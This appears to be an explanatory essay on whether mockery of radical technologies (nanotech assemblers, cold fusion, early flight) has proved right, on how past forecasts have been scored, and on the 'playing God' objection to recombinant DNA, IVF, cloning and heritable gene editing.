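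He also described how assemblers might go wrong. Suppose an assembler copies itself in 1,000 seconds and each copy does the same. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though in practice they would run out of raw material first. The fear that escaped assemblers might consume the living world to make more of themselves became known as "grey goo".

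The alarm reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from earlier dangers because their products could copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could do enormous harm. He wanted people to give up some lines of research altogether.

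Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, answered in Scientific American in 2001 that such machines could not exist. His first objection, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that an assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms around the place where a bond forms, and there would be no room for them because fingers are themselves made of atoms. His second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that the atom being moved would often bond to the finger and stay attached.

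Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of that kind. In an exchange of letters that Chemical & Engineering News printed in December 2003, he pointed out that enzymes bring molecules together without fingers, and so does the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins by following genetic instructions. Smalley accepted the comparison but objected that enzymes work in water, and that such chemistry cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and use mechanical devices to position reactive molecules. Smalley told him that he was living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them, and ended by complaining that Drexler and his circle "have scared our children".

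Smalley's objection about fingers is a good one, but it applies to a machine that Drexler had not designed. Smalley's later argument was stronger. It left Drexler relying on chemistry that worked in theory but that nobody had shown in a laboratory, although Smalley did not prove such chemistry impossible.

British newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the expression. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. In July 2004 they reported no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines of this kind in the foreseeable future. They gave much more attention to the risk that people might breathe in or absorb tiny manufactured particles whose effects nobody had tested. Drexler himself wrote that year, with Chris Phoenix, that molecular manufacturing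 did not need free-roaming replicators and that building a runaway one would take deliberate and difficult engineering.

Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Physicists can push single atoms across a surface, and three chemists won a Nobel Prize in 2016 for molecular machines, but neither technology can build whatever a user wants. People who doubted in 1986 that assemblers would transform the world in their working lives were right, but nobody has shown whether those who called assemblers impossible were right.

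Sceptics were more clearly right about cold fusion. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced fusion in a jar on a laboratory bench, and commentators began to talk of limitless cheap energy. Physicists objected that the neutrons were missing. Ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen releases a neutron about half the time, so one watt of it should produce about a trillion neutrons a second. That would kill anyone who worked beside the jar for a few hours, but Pons and Fleischmann were unharmed. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment found nothing, and no power station has been built using cold fusion.

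### Why the famous examples mislead

We remember Newcomb's essay because the Wrights flew. If the Wrights had failed, the essay would seem sensible and few people would remember it. Writers collect mockery that turned out to be wrong because it makes a good story, but hardly anyone collects mockery of schemes that failed. A list made this way would show the mockers wrong nearly every time, even if they had been right about 99 predictions in 100.

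Even in the history of flight, some of the mockery was right. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) reprints another New York Times editorial, of 10 December 1903, which advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money on airships. Langley's machine had just crashed for the second time, and it never carried a man while he lived. The editorial looks absurd now because it appeared a week before the Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk. Earlier, Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000 on a flying machine and given up, the French government had paid for another that failed, and Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher had died in their gliders. Anyone who mocked each new powered machine would have been right many times before the Wrights succeeded.

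Carl Sagan observed that people laughed at the Wright brothers, but that "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". The Wrights later recalled that the public had classed believers in flight with inventors of perpetual motion. *Historical Perspective*, a page on a site about an eighteenth-century wheel that supposedly turned for ever, retells the story of Newcomb's mistake. The story can be used to defend perpetual motion as easily as rockets, so it is a weak argument for either.

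Clarke's lists support the same conclusion. *Welcome to the Future* reproduces his selection of inventions that people had long expected, which includes flying machines, submarines and telephones alongside levitation, invisibility, immortality and communication with the dead. His other list, of things nobody had predicted, includes X-rays, so there were no predictions of them to mock.

Some of the best quotations are also false or have lost their context. Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, is supposed to have said in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. Researchers have found no record of it, and his report for that year described a growing number of patents. The prediction of a world market for about five computers, usually credited to Thomas Watson of IBM, also has no known source. The editorial about Goddard circulates with the wrong year. Newcomb's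 sentence about a complete demonstration is genuine, but people often date it to the weeks before Kitty Hawk. It appears in *Side-lights on Astronomy*, and Newcomb explains in the preface that the chapter combines his 1903 essay with an article from another magazine. People who quote him seldom include a hopeful line from the 1903 essay, preserved by Today in Science History, that the twentieth century would "quite likely" find forces to fly us between continents.

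### Scoring old forecasts

The remedy is to score every prediction in a set chosen without regard to how the predictions turned out. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?" Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard.

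The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Among the worst were months of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. He attributes accurate long-range forecasts to steady trends in the underlying technology, which falling costs sustain by letting more people experiment.

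Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list. They treated a second list of 25 less likely innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that this means chances of roughly 17 to 83 percent, so they must have put the main hundred above 83 percent. A reader who disbelieved all hundred would have been right about 55 of them, more than Kahn and Wiener got right.

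Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions by three writers famous for their fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, who discusses the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, commissioned the work because critics had cited the poor record of futurists against his views on advanced AI. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. The figures below cover predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, and the hit rates exclude ambiguous results. "Difficult" predictions are those that went beyond the trends of their time or were unusually detailed.

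| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky thinks this record is respectable for people who were guessing off the cuff, and he is particularly impressed by Asimov, who said in 1964 that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read books. He concedes that there is no benchmark for a good record. Counting ambiguous results as misses lowers the hit rates to 35, 40 and 28 percent. The scoring also depends on judgement. Arb first marked Heinlein correct for predicting that one electronic brain would control all aircraft, then agreed to change this to ambiguous after a reader objected. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language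 model to rescore one of Asimov's articles, and its scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out.

Bolder forecasters seem to do worse over longer periods. Karnofsky reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between true and false, but among his 1999 predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

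None of these studies recorded which predictions people mocked, and as far as anyone knows no such record exists, so no one has measured how often the mockers were right. The scores suggest they were right more often than the famous quotations imply. Even serious authors writing for an interested public were wrong about half the time or more, and predictions of changes to the basic conditions of human life probably fail much more often than predictions of better telephones.

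### How much should mockery count?

If most radical predictions fail, a mocker can be right most of the time by mocking all of them, without knowing anything. A listener needs to know whether mockery helps to separate the predictions that will come true from the rest.

If 2 percent of 10,000 radical predictions came true, and people mocked 70 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones, they would mock 140 true predictions and 8,820 false ones. The mockers would be right more than 98 percent of the time. Yet learning that a prediction was mocked would lower our estimate of its chance of being true only from 2 percent to about 1.6 percent (140 in 8,960).

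Suppose critics produce a specific technical refutation, of the kind physicists aimed at cold fusion, for 10 percent of the true predictions and 60 percent of the false ones. The refuted predictions would then include 20 true ones and 5,880 false ones, so the chance that a refuted prediction is true is about 0.3 percent. A refutation cuts the chance to about a sixth of what it was, because refutations are six times as common among false predictions as among true ones. Mockery lowers the chance much less, because it is only about 1.3 times as common among false predictions.

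Nobody has measured these rates, and mockery from people who are good at spotting false predictions would deserve more attention. If a prediction started with a 45 percent chance of being right, like an average item on Kahn and Wiener's list, the same refutation would lower it to about 12 percent, which is still too high to ignore if the consequences would be serious. In the example, being mocked also slightly lowers the odds that a prediction is right, so ridicule is not a sign that someone is ahead of their time.

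We can therefore learn little from the tone of a dismissal but a good deal from its reasons, which other people can check. The most useful check is whether the objection applies to what the inventor actually proposes. Newcomb's scaling law applied to enlarged copies flying at the same speed, which the Wrights did not need to build. The objection that neutrons were missing applied directly to the fusion that Pons and Fleischmann had announced. Szilard accepted Rutherford's objection about protons and looked for a particle that nuclei do not repel.

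## What became of the charge that biologists were playing God?

Proving that a technology works doesn't settle whether anyone should use it. Since the early 1970s biologists have learned to move genes between species, fertilise human eggs outside the body, clone mammals and edit embryos, and each time critics have accused them of playing God. The disputes ended differently. Engineered microbes now make insulin for people with diabetes, and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a routine treatment for infertility. Doctors can give patients gene therapies that regulators have approved. Cloning a human being, or editing genes that a child will pass on, is still illegal in much of the world.

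### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. The biologists doing the work were the first to worry about it. Paul Berg's group at Stanford University had joined genes from a gut bacterium to DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in mice and hamsters. If the group put this DNA into living bacteria related to those in the human gut, some might escape, and nobody knew whether they could then multiply and carry a cancer gene into people.

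On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and the other would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

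About 150 scientists, four lawyers and a large group of journalists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that the danger was the reason for the meeting but that the scientists were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be".

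The organisers limited the agenda to safety. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that they left biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people for later because these still seemed far off. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), complained that they had discussed "the means, not the ends". Their choice made agreement easier, since people with different views of nature can agree about safety measures such as air filters. But the questions they had left out came up sixteen months later in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

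Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge for some of the riskier experiments. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. He warned that the scientists might produce an incurable disease or "even a monster". In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room could not follow their abbreviations. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who was there, recalls in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* that some opponents thought moving genes between species "was violating God's law in some deep sense".

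Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, made a secular objection. He told the council that if the people responsible for public safety were willing to say there was absolutely no danger, they were the last people he would trust with his health.

The council voted 5–4 on 7 July to halt the riskier experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research*, and later extended the halt by three more. It also appointed a board of ordinary citizens, who heard about 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council made almost all of their recommendations law the next month, and even Vellucci voted in favour.

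The rules applied to private companies as well as universities, and companies came to Cambridge. In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), the former councillor David Clem says that the city became the place to go "because the rules were established". Clem later made a career of developing property for biotechnology firms, so he has reason to like this account, but Phillip Sharp, a founder of the drug company Biogen, agrees that the settled rules removed a lot of uncertainty. King, who wanted stronger rules and still distrusts the safety claims other scientists made, calls the result a step forward and says it did not stop his colleagues from becoming millionaires.

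Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The geneticist George Church, who worked with Gilbert at the time, thinks people were too frightened of accidents and ignored the possibility that somebody might engineer a disease on purpose. We can learn little about the risk of deliberate misuse from a good safety record with accidents.

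### How a commission translated the phrase

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could patent a living organism, a bacterium engineered to eat oil. Four days later the general secretaries of the main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic umbrella bodies in the United States issued a letter calling on President Carter to act. "Those who would play God will be tempted as never before," they wrote. They meant people who would use genetics to "correct" others' minds and societies to suit their own vision of humanity, a concern close to the older complaint about control over people. They also asked who would control the experiments, who would benefit and who would suffer if things went wrong. They pointed out that a government can ban a dangerous chemical but may not be able to recall something that reproduces.

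The President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, whose staff director was Capron, the lawyer from Asilomar, took up the letter. Its report, *Splicing Life* (1982), is still one of the most careful attempts to work out what the charge means. The commissioners asked the three religious bodies to appoint scholars who could explain it. None of them argued that gene splicing was wrong in itself. They said that people had a duty to use their God-given powers for human benefit, but they worried about particular uses.

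The commissioners then distinguished several things a person might mean by "playing God" and looked in each for a question a government could act on.

| What the speaker might mean | The commission's reply | What is left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| People are about to understand how life works | This is awe, and not really an objection | How to teach the public enough to take part |
| Scientists are interfering with nature | So do spectacles and heart surgery, so someone must say why this is worse | Whether to allow only cures, or improvements to healthy people too |
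| Scientists are crossing the lines between species | So do breeders of mules and tangelos, and genes sometimes cross without human help | How to stop a mistake that can reproduce, and whether anyone may make a partly human animal |
| People lack the wisdom for such power | This is a fair warning about consequences | Who should oversee the work, and who must prove that it is safe or dangerous |

They recommended an oversight body that scientists would not dominate and that would be independent of the National Institutes of Health, which was both paying for most of the research and overseeing it. For laboratory work, the burden of proof had already moved from scientists, who in the mid-1970s had to show that an experiment was safe, to opponents, who by 1982 had to show that it was dangerous.

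This translation was fair to the three religious leaders, who had mostly asked about control and consequences. It was less fair to people who think the act itself is wrong, and the commissioners admitted that weighing risks against benefits makes little sense as a reply to them. They took seriously one such worry, about creating a partly human creature whose intelligence might make it useful but would also make it wrong to use as a slave. They left the matter for further study because nobody could make such a creature yet.

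The translation did not satisfy everyone. In June 1983 about sixty Christian leaders asked Congress to ban changes to the human germline (eggs, sperm and early embryos), whose genes pass to later generations. The signers ranged from Jerry Falwell of the conservative Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning magazine Sojourners (*Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering*, Christianity Today, 1983). They argued in their resolution that once people start engineering human genes "there is really no logical place to stop" (quoted in Hilts, *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*, 1983).

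In practice, regulators did draw a line between gene therapy that affects only the patient, which they allowed, and germline changes, which they did not. Treatment of patients began in the United States in 1990 under federal review, and it continued even after a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial in 1999. The commission had already given a practical reason for doubting the value of germline changes. If both parents carry a recessive disease, each embryo has a one in four chance of having it. A doctor who could not tell which embryos were affected would have to risk, on average, three healthy ones for every one that needed treatment.

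### In vitro fertilisation

In IVF a doctor takes eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilises them in a dish and puts an embryo into her womb. A Harris poll in 1969 found that most Americans thought making "test-tube babies" was against God's will. According to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), James Watson started the American ethical debate in January 1971 by warning Congress that the research might lead to human cloning. Watson had practical worries about cloning and later accepted the label of playing God.

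The theologian Paul Ramsey made the most troublesome objection in 1972. He argued that doctors cannot know whether IVF harms children until they have produced children with it, since animal tests can reduce the doubt but not remove it. The first child therefore bears a risk it never agreed to so that others can learn whether the method is safe. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *2007 Paul Ramsey Award Winner* (2007) explains with approval Ramsey's view that this is an unjust experiment on a possible future child. On this argument, good results cannot justify the first attempt, because nobody has them yet.

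Leon Kass, a biologist turned philosopher, raised the same objection in 1971. He also feared that doctors would discard embryos and that laboratory conception would encourage people to think of children as things they had manufactured. The editors of the Journal of the American Medical Association called for a moratorium when they announced Ramsey's essay.

One reply is that this child could not have existed without IVF, so it is hard to say that a slightly risky beginning made it worse off. Ramsey could answer that a merely possible child has no interest in being born, so there is no benefit to set against the risk. But his argument also comes close to condemning ordinary conception, which is hazardous too. The Ethics Advisory Board cites an estimate that only 37 percent of fertilised human eggs survive to birth. Parents who conceive naturally do not know that their child will be healthy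 either, though they have evidence about the odds from thousands of generations.

Joseph Fletcher, the ethicist who wrote "Let's play God", had no such doubts. In *The Ethics of Genetic Control* (1974) he argued that laboratory methods of reproduction were better than the usual one. He went much further, suspecting that he would favour making man-machine hybrids for dull or dangerous jobs such as testing polluted areas. *Notes on the Moral Literature*, a survey in a Catholic theological journal, reports that he dismissed the objection to sacrificing embryos as "a priori metarational opinion", a kind of faith. But Fletcher's own position was no more scientific, because no experiment can prove that an embryo lacks moral standing.

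Louise Brown was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978, after the physiologist Robert Edwards and the surgeon Patrick Steptoe had tried in vitro fertilization many times without success. Before her birth, London tabloids were calling her "Our Miracle Baby" while critics spoke of Frankenstein, according to Time's *July 25, 1978*. Thomas Kelly of the Catholic bishops' conference, who two years later was one of the three signers of the letter to Carter, said that science's ability to alter conception did not give it the moral right to do so.

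Most Americans disagreed with Kelly. Gallup interviewed 2,684 adults between 4 and 7 August and found that 60 percent favoured IVF and 28 percent opposed it (Kiefer 2003, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*). Just over half said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. The wording of the question may have increased support, since it asked people to choose between opposing IVF as "not natural" and favouring it because it helped childless couples.

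A Harris poll of 1,501 American women the same month found more mixed views. Eighty-five percent thought IVF should be an option for couples who could not have children without it. But 63 percent wanted to ban it as standard practice until researchers knew whether it caused birth defects, and half opposed federal money for that research. Many of these women approved of IVF but shared Ramsey's worry about the first children. Researchers could do some of the work with animals or unimplanted embryos, but they would need more IVF births to find out whether the procedure caused birth defects.

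*Happy Birthday, Louise*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, denies that Louise Brown's birth changed people's minds about IVF. The Center, an American group that campaigns against human cloning and designer babies, says the public liked IVF from the start and accuses those who expect people to get used to cloning and designer babies of rewriting history. The August polls support its claim about IVF for the days after the birth. The 1969 Harris poll suggests that opinion had been worse before, but it asked about God's will, while Gallup asked in 1978 about helping couples, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the wording.

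Approval of IVF rose afterwards. In Australia, support for its use by infertile married couples went from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. By 2018 doctors had helped to produce more than 8 million IVF babies. In May 2024 Gallup found that 82 percent of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10 percent considered it wrong. Illinois Baptist reported those figures as Southern Baptists were debating a resolution critical of IVF. Only 49 percent of Americans accepted destroying unused frozen embryos, and the Catholic Church still rejects IVF altogether. The birth of healthy children over decades addressed the fear that IVF would harm them, but not the moral objection to discarding embryos.

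The United States and Britain handled IVF differently. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US health department, found IVF research "acceptable from an ethical standpoint", by which it meant defensible but still open to legitimate dispute. It proposed a limit of fourteen days for growing embryos in the laboratory. Federal rules required the board's approval before such research could be funded, but the government let the board lapse. There was therefore no federal money until Congress removed the requirement in 1993, and IVF developed in private clinics. In 1990 Britain passed a law that put clinics and embryo research under a licensing authority, with the same fourteen-day limit.

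### Dolly, Venter and the edited babies

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. They had put the nuclei of adult cells into 277 eggs and got one live lamb. Kass responded with an essay, "The Wisdom of Repugnance". He wrote that the disgust most people feel at cloning a human being could be "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", even if they cannot say exactly what is wrong, and he compared it to horror at incest or cannibalism. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that once repelled them.

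Kass also gave reasons, arguing that a clone would grow up being compared with someone who had already lived with the same genes, that parents would be choosing a child's whole genetic make-up, and that the first attempts would be unethical experiments. Ramsey had already raised the last objection. Dolly made it much harder to dismiss, because a success rate of one in 277 is tolerable in sheep breeding but no responsible doctor would offer it to a patient.

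Craig Venter's team announced in May 2010 that it had built a bacterium's entire genome from chemicals and used it to take over a cell of a related species. Simons recalls that the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, had said of Venter's earlier work that "God has competition", and newspapers now accused him of playing God. But the Vatican's newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano, called the work good engineering that had replaced one part of a living thing without creating life. President Obama asked a bioethics commission to review the work. It recommended continued monitoring and saw no need for a moratorium, so the research went on under much the same rules as other genetic engineering.

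He Jiankui had a very different reception. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. ABC News asked in a headline, which Tania Lombrozo quotes in Nautilus, whether this was "scientific advancement or playing God". Most scientists objected more specifically that the girls bore the risk of the editing for very little benefit, because doctors already had a reliable way to prevent their father, who had HIV, from passing it on. He Jiankui had also worked largely in secret. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, called the episode a failure of self-regulation by scientists. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

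Bans on heritable genetic modification and human cloning are widespread but uneven. A 2020 survey of national policies by the philosopher Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used spending bills to stop the drug regulator from considering clinical trials that involve such embryos. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal ban, though several states have their own. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby.

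### What separated the accepted practices from the forbidden ones?

Safety explains why regulators relaxed the rules for recombinant DNA, but it doesn't explain the timing of public approval for IVF. Gallup found 60 percent in favour when the only published evidence about children conceived by IVF was one healthy baby less than two weeks old. People could see a couple who had wanted a child for years and now had one.

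The different treatment of food and medicine also suggests that visible beneficiaries matter. Berg found it paradoxical that some nations ban genetically modified plants and animals from their food supply but allow drugs made with the same techniques. Someone with diabetes knows what engineered insulin is for, whereas a shopper gains little from maize that is easier to farm. The comparison is imperfect, because crops grow outdoors and can spread their genes, while the bacteria that make insulin stay in steel tanks.

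Heritable editing has not been proven safe, and few people need it, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Infertile couples who wanted a child from their own eggs and sperm had no such alternative to IVF. Human cloning would help even fewer people than heritable editing.

The kind of line a technology crosses also seems to matter, though less than the strictest critics hoped. Since 2015 British law has let clinics replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with a donor's. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, so girls born this way can pass the change to their children. Parliament still allowed it, under licence, for women at risk of having gravely ill babies. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025. The change was small, with an obvious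 patient and a regulator, and it gained an acceptance that He Jiankui's experiment did not.

The objection to human cloning is the one most likely to persist even if the procedure were proved safe. Gallup has asked Americans about human cloning since 2001, and well under a fifth have called it morally acceptable. But nobody knows what they would say if cloning were safe and they saw a grateful family in the news, and Ramsey's problem makes it difficult to find out. Edwards and Steptoe got past that problem by going ahead with IVF before anyone could prove it was safe for children. Doctors who obey today's bans on cloning and heritable gene editing cannot produce the children whose health would show whether the bans are still needed.

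## Is "playing God" a sound objection?

Some people would object to human cloning even if doctors could do it safely, and many of them would say that the doctors were playing God. Scientists often dismiss this as a slogan. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card* (2020), treats it as an argument and sets it out in three lines:

1. We should not play God.
2. Using technology T amounts to playing God.
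3. So we should not use T.

The objection is that playing God is morally wrong, that genetic engineers play God, and that what they do is therefore wrong. The conclusion follows if "playing God" means the same thing in both premises, but most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition. If the phrase covers every attempt to change the course of nature, then genetic engineers do play God, but the first premise is false because it would forbid setting a broken leg. If it means recklessly using a power one cannot manage, hardly anyone will dispute the first premise, but a critic must then show that genetic engineers are reckless. Using the narrow meaning in the first premise and the broad one in the second does not establish the conclusion. Philosophers have suggested several meanings for the phrase, and the argument needs one that makes both premises true.

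### God's domain and nature's

Taken most literally, the "playing God" objection means that some decisions are not ours to make. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whom Simons quotes, describes this as the idea that "those matters are really in the care of God". A believer who accepts this can object without evidence of danger, because making the decision would be wrong even if no harm came of it.

The usual objection to the charge of playing God, as the philosopher Gordon Graham put it, is that if there is no God then nobody can usurp God's function. This answers the charge for atheists, but believers still have to find out where God's domain begins. The early Christian writer Tertullian thought that dyeing cloth was a sin but weaving it was not. Kirkham explains that colour supposedly belonged to the nature God had given a thing, while weaving only rearranged the fibres. Drawing on Plato,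 she adds that people who claim to know God's will on such matters are themselves playing God.

The bioethicist John Harris called the idea of "playing God" a "non-starter". In a passage Kirkham quotes, he argues that nobody who takes an antibiotic or vaccinates a child can believe that God is doing a great job unaided. Kirkham replies that parents may think God or nature does a good job in general and still see protecting children as part of the human role. Those beliefs are consistent, but parents who hold them still need a way to tell which tasks belong to humans.

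Christian theology gives the charge less support than one might expect. The theologian Ted Peters, who wrote a book on the phrase "playing God", argues that it has no place in Christian theology. As Mizrahi reports, Peters would ask whether a technology serves what is good and makes people more able to love, not whether it changes what God created. Okorie and Ogunsoto (2025), in *Playing God Argument and the Transhumanists’ Dream of a Brave New World*, go further and defend transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. They point out that many Christians believe God gave humans dominion over the earth, and that Psalm 82 calls humans gods. But in the next verse God warns these gods that they will die like men, so the psalm is a poor text to cite in support of a project to abolish death.

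Critics also complain that God's domain shrinks with each discovery. If it consists of whatever people cannot yet do, nobody can ever trespass on it, because anything a scientist learns to do stops belonging to God. This is a good reply to somewho defines God's domain by the limits of human ability, but not to a believer who draws the line on other grounds. For example, a believer may hold that only God should decide when an innocent person dies, even though people have always been able to kill.

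In the secular version of the argument, nature takes God's place and the offence is interfering with it. John Weckert objects in his chapter *Playing God* (2016) that if humans are part of nature, then everything we do is "as natural as birds building nests". Okorie and Ogunsoto add that if nature means only what exists apart from people, then human bodies fall outside it, so altering them doesn't interfere with nature. This second point is weaker, since human genes existed long before anyone could edit them.

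Kirkham finds the same dispute in Shakespeare's *The Winter's Tale*. Perdita refuses to grow streaked gillyflowers because gardeners helped create them. Polixenes answers that gardeners are part of nature too, so "the art itself is nature". Perdita agrees but still refuses to plant them. Kirkham doesn't think she is obtuse, because we see ourselves both as part of nature and as agents who act on it.

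That may be so, but Perdita still needs a reason to think the flowers are bad. Being unnatural doesn't make them bad, since spectacles are unnatural too, and smallpox is natural. Kirkham herself accepts that there is no obvious connection between what is natural and what is good, and she notes that people have used the idea of unnatural acts to justify mistreating homosexuals. What strikes us as unnatural also seems to depend largely on what we are used to, since hardly anyone now worries about grafted fruit trees. So if "playing God" means interfering with nature, the first line of the argument is false. This reading also hardly applies to AI, which is not designed to alter any living thing.

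### The maker's motives and the sense of a gift

Kirkham argues that when people say a scientist is playing God, they are asking "what sort of person would want to do that". One American survey respondent quoted by Mizrahi seems to have had this in mind. The respondent said that making a fish glow would not benefit humankind and would be playing God to entertain people instead of helping them. Mizrahi takes this as a worry that the glowing fish would not be worth the risk, but the respondent did not mention any risk and was complaining that the purpose was frivolous.

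Kirkham argues partly against the philosopher Ruth Chadwick, who understood the charge as a warning about unforeseeable consequences. If Chadwick were right, an experiment that turned out well would no longer count as playing God, but people do not use the phrase that way. Kirkham compares playing God to stealing a pie when one isn't hungry, which she thinks is wrong because it is greedy, not because the thief might be caught.

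Simons finds Kirkham's reading artificial, because people who call a technology unnatural appear to be talking about the technology itself. Coady complains that if playing God is to be a specific charge, "it had better not collapse into just any form of wrong-doing". A reviewer of Kirkham's paper raised the more serious problem that we may call scientists proud only because we have already decided that they crossed a line, in which case we need to know where the line is. Kirkham answers that people without religious beliefs make the charge too, so the judgement about pride must come first. But unbelievers also recognise lines that nobody should cross, such as other people's rights.

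Inventors' motives are a poor guide to whether anyone should use their technology. A vain chemist can discover a good medicine, and a humble team could build the same dangerous machine as an arrogant one. Motives matter more when we decide whom to trust, since people who want glory have a reason to skip safety tests.

Michael Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, also objects to an attitude, but says more exactly what it would destroy. He asks what would still be wrong with cloning and genetic enhancement if they were safe. One of his examples is a Virginia clinic that sorted sperm before conception so that parents could choose a child's sex. The clinic discarded no embryos, and it was unlikely to produce a surplus of boys because it accepted only couples who wanted a child of the sex they had fewer of.

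If choosing a child's traits is still wrong, Sandel thinks the reason is the parents' "drive to mastery", which makes it harder to appreciate life as a gift. Because parents normally cannot choose what their children will be like, they learn what the theologian William May calls "openness to the unbidden". Sandel does not object to medicine, because healing a child lets the child's natural abilities flourish.

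Sandel offers secular reasons for caring about this. Parents who cannot choose their children's traits learn humility. People also don't bear responsibility for things they could not have chosen, whereas if enhancement were available, a coach might blame a basketball player for being too short. And people who know their talents came by luck have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky. These are predictions about how people would behave, and Sandel admits the last is speculative.

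Guy Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, replies that wanting control is not the same as being wilful. Parents who choose traits that will help their child live well are serving the child's welfare, which lies outside their own will. Parents who only want to impose an arbitrary will might as well choose traits at random, as natural reproduction already does. Kahane adds that if God exists then nothing happens by pure chance, so openness to chance suits an atheist better than a believer. He also suggests that people who want to forbid enhancement are themselves trying to master the future. That criticism applies to people campaigning for a ban, but not to a couple who decline to choose.

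Kahane's first reply is the strongest. Sandel could answer that loving parents can still turn a child into a project, as he thinks pushy parents already do with tutors and tennis camps. But if parents do this without genetic engineering, banning genetic engineering would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Acting as if we were God

Coady also suggested a reading of the charge that unbelievers can accept. They can object to people who act as if they had the attributes that God, if there were one, would have. Mizrahi develops this idea using the traditional picture of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a being would never lose control of a technology, be surprised by its effects or misuse it, and people who play God pretend that the same is true of them.

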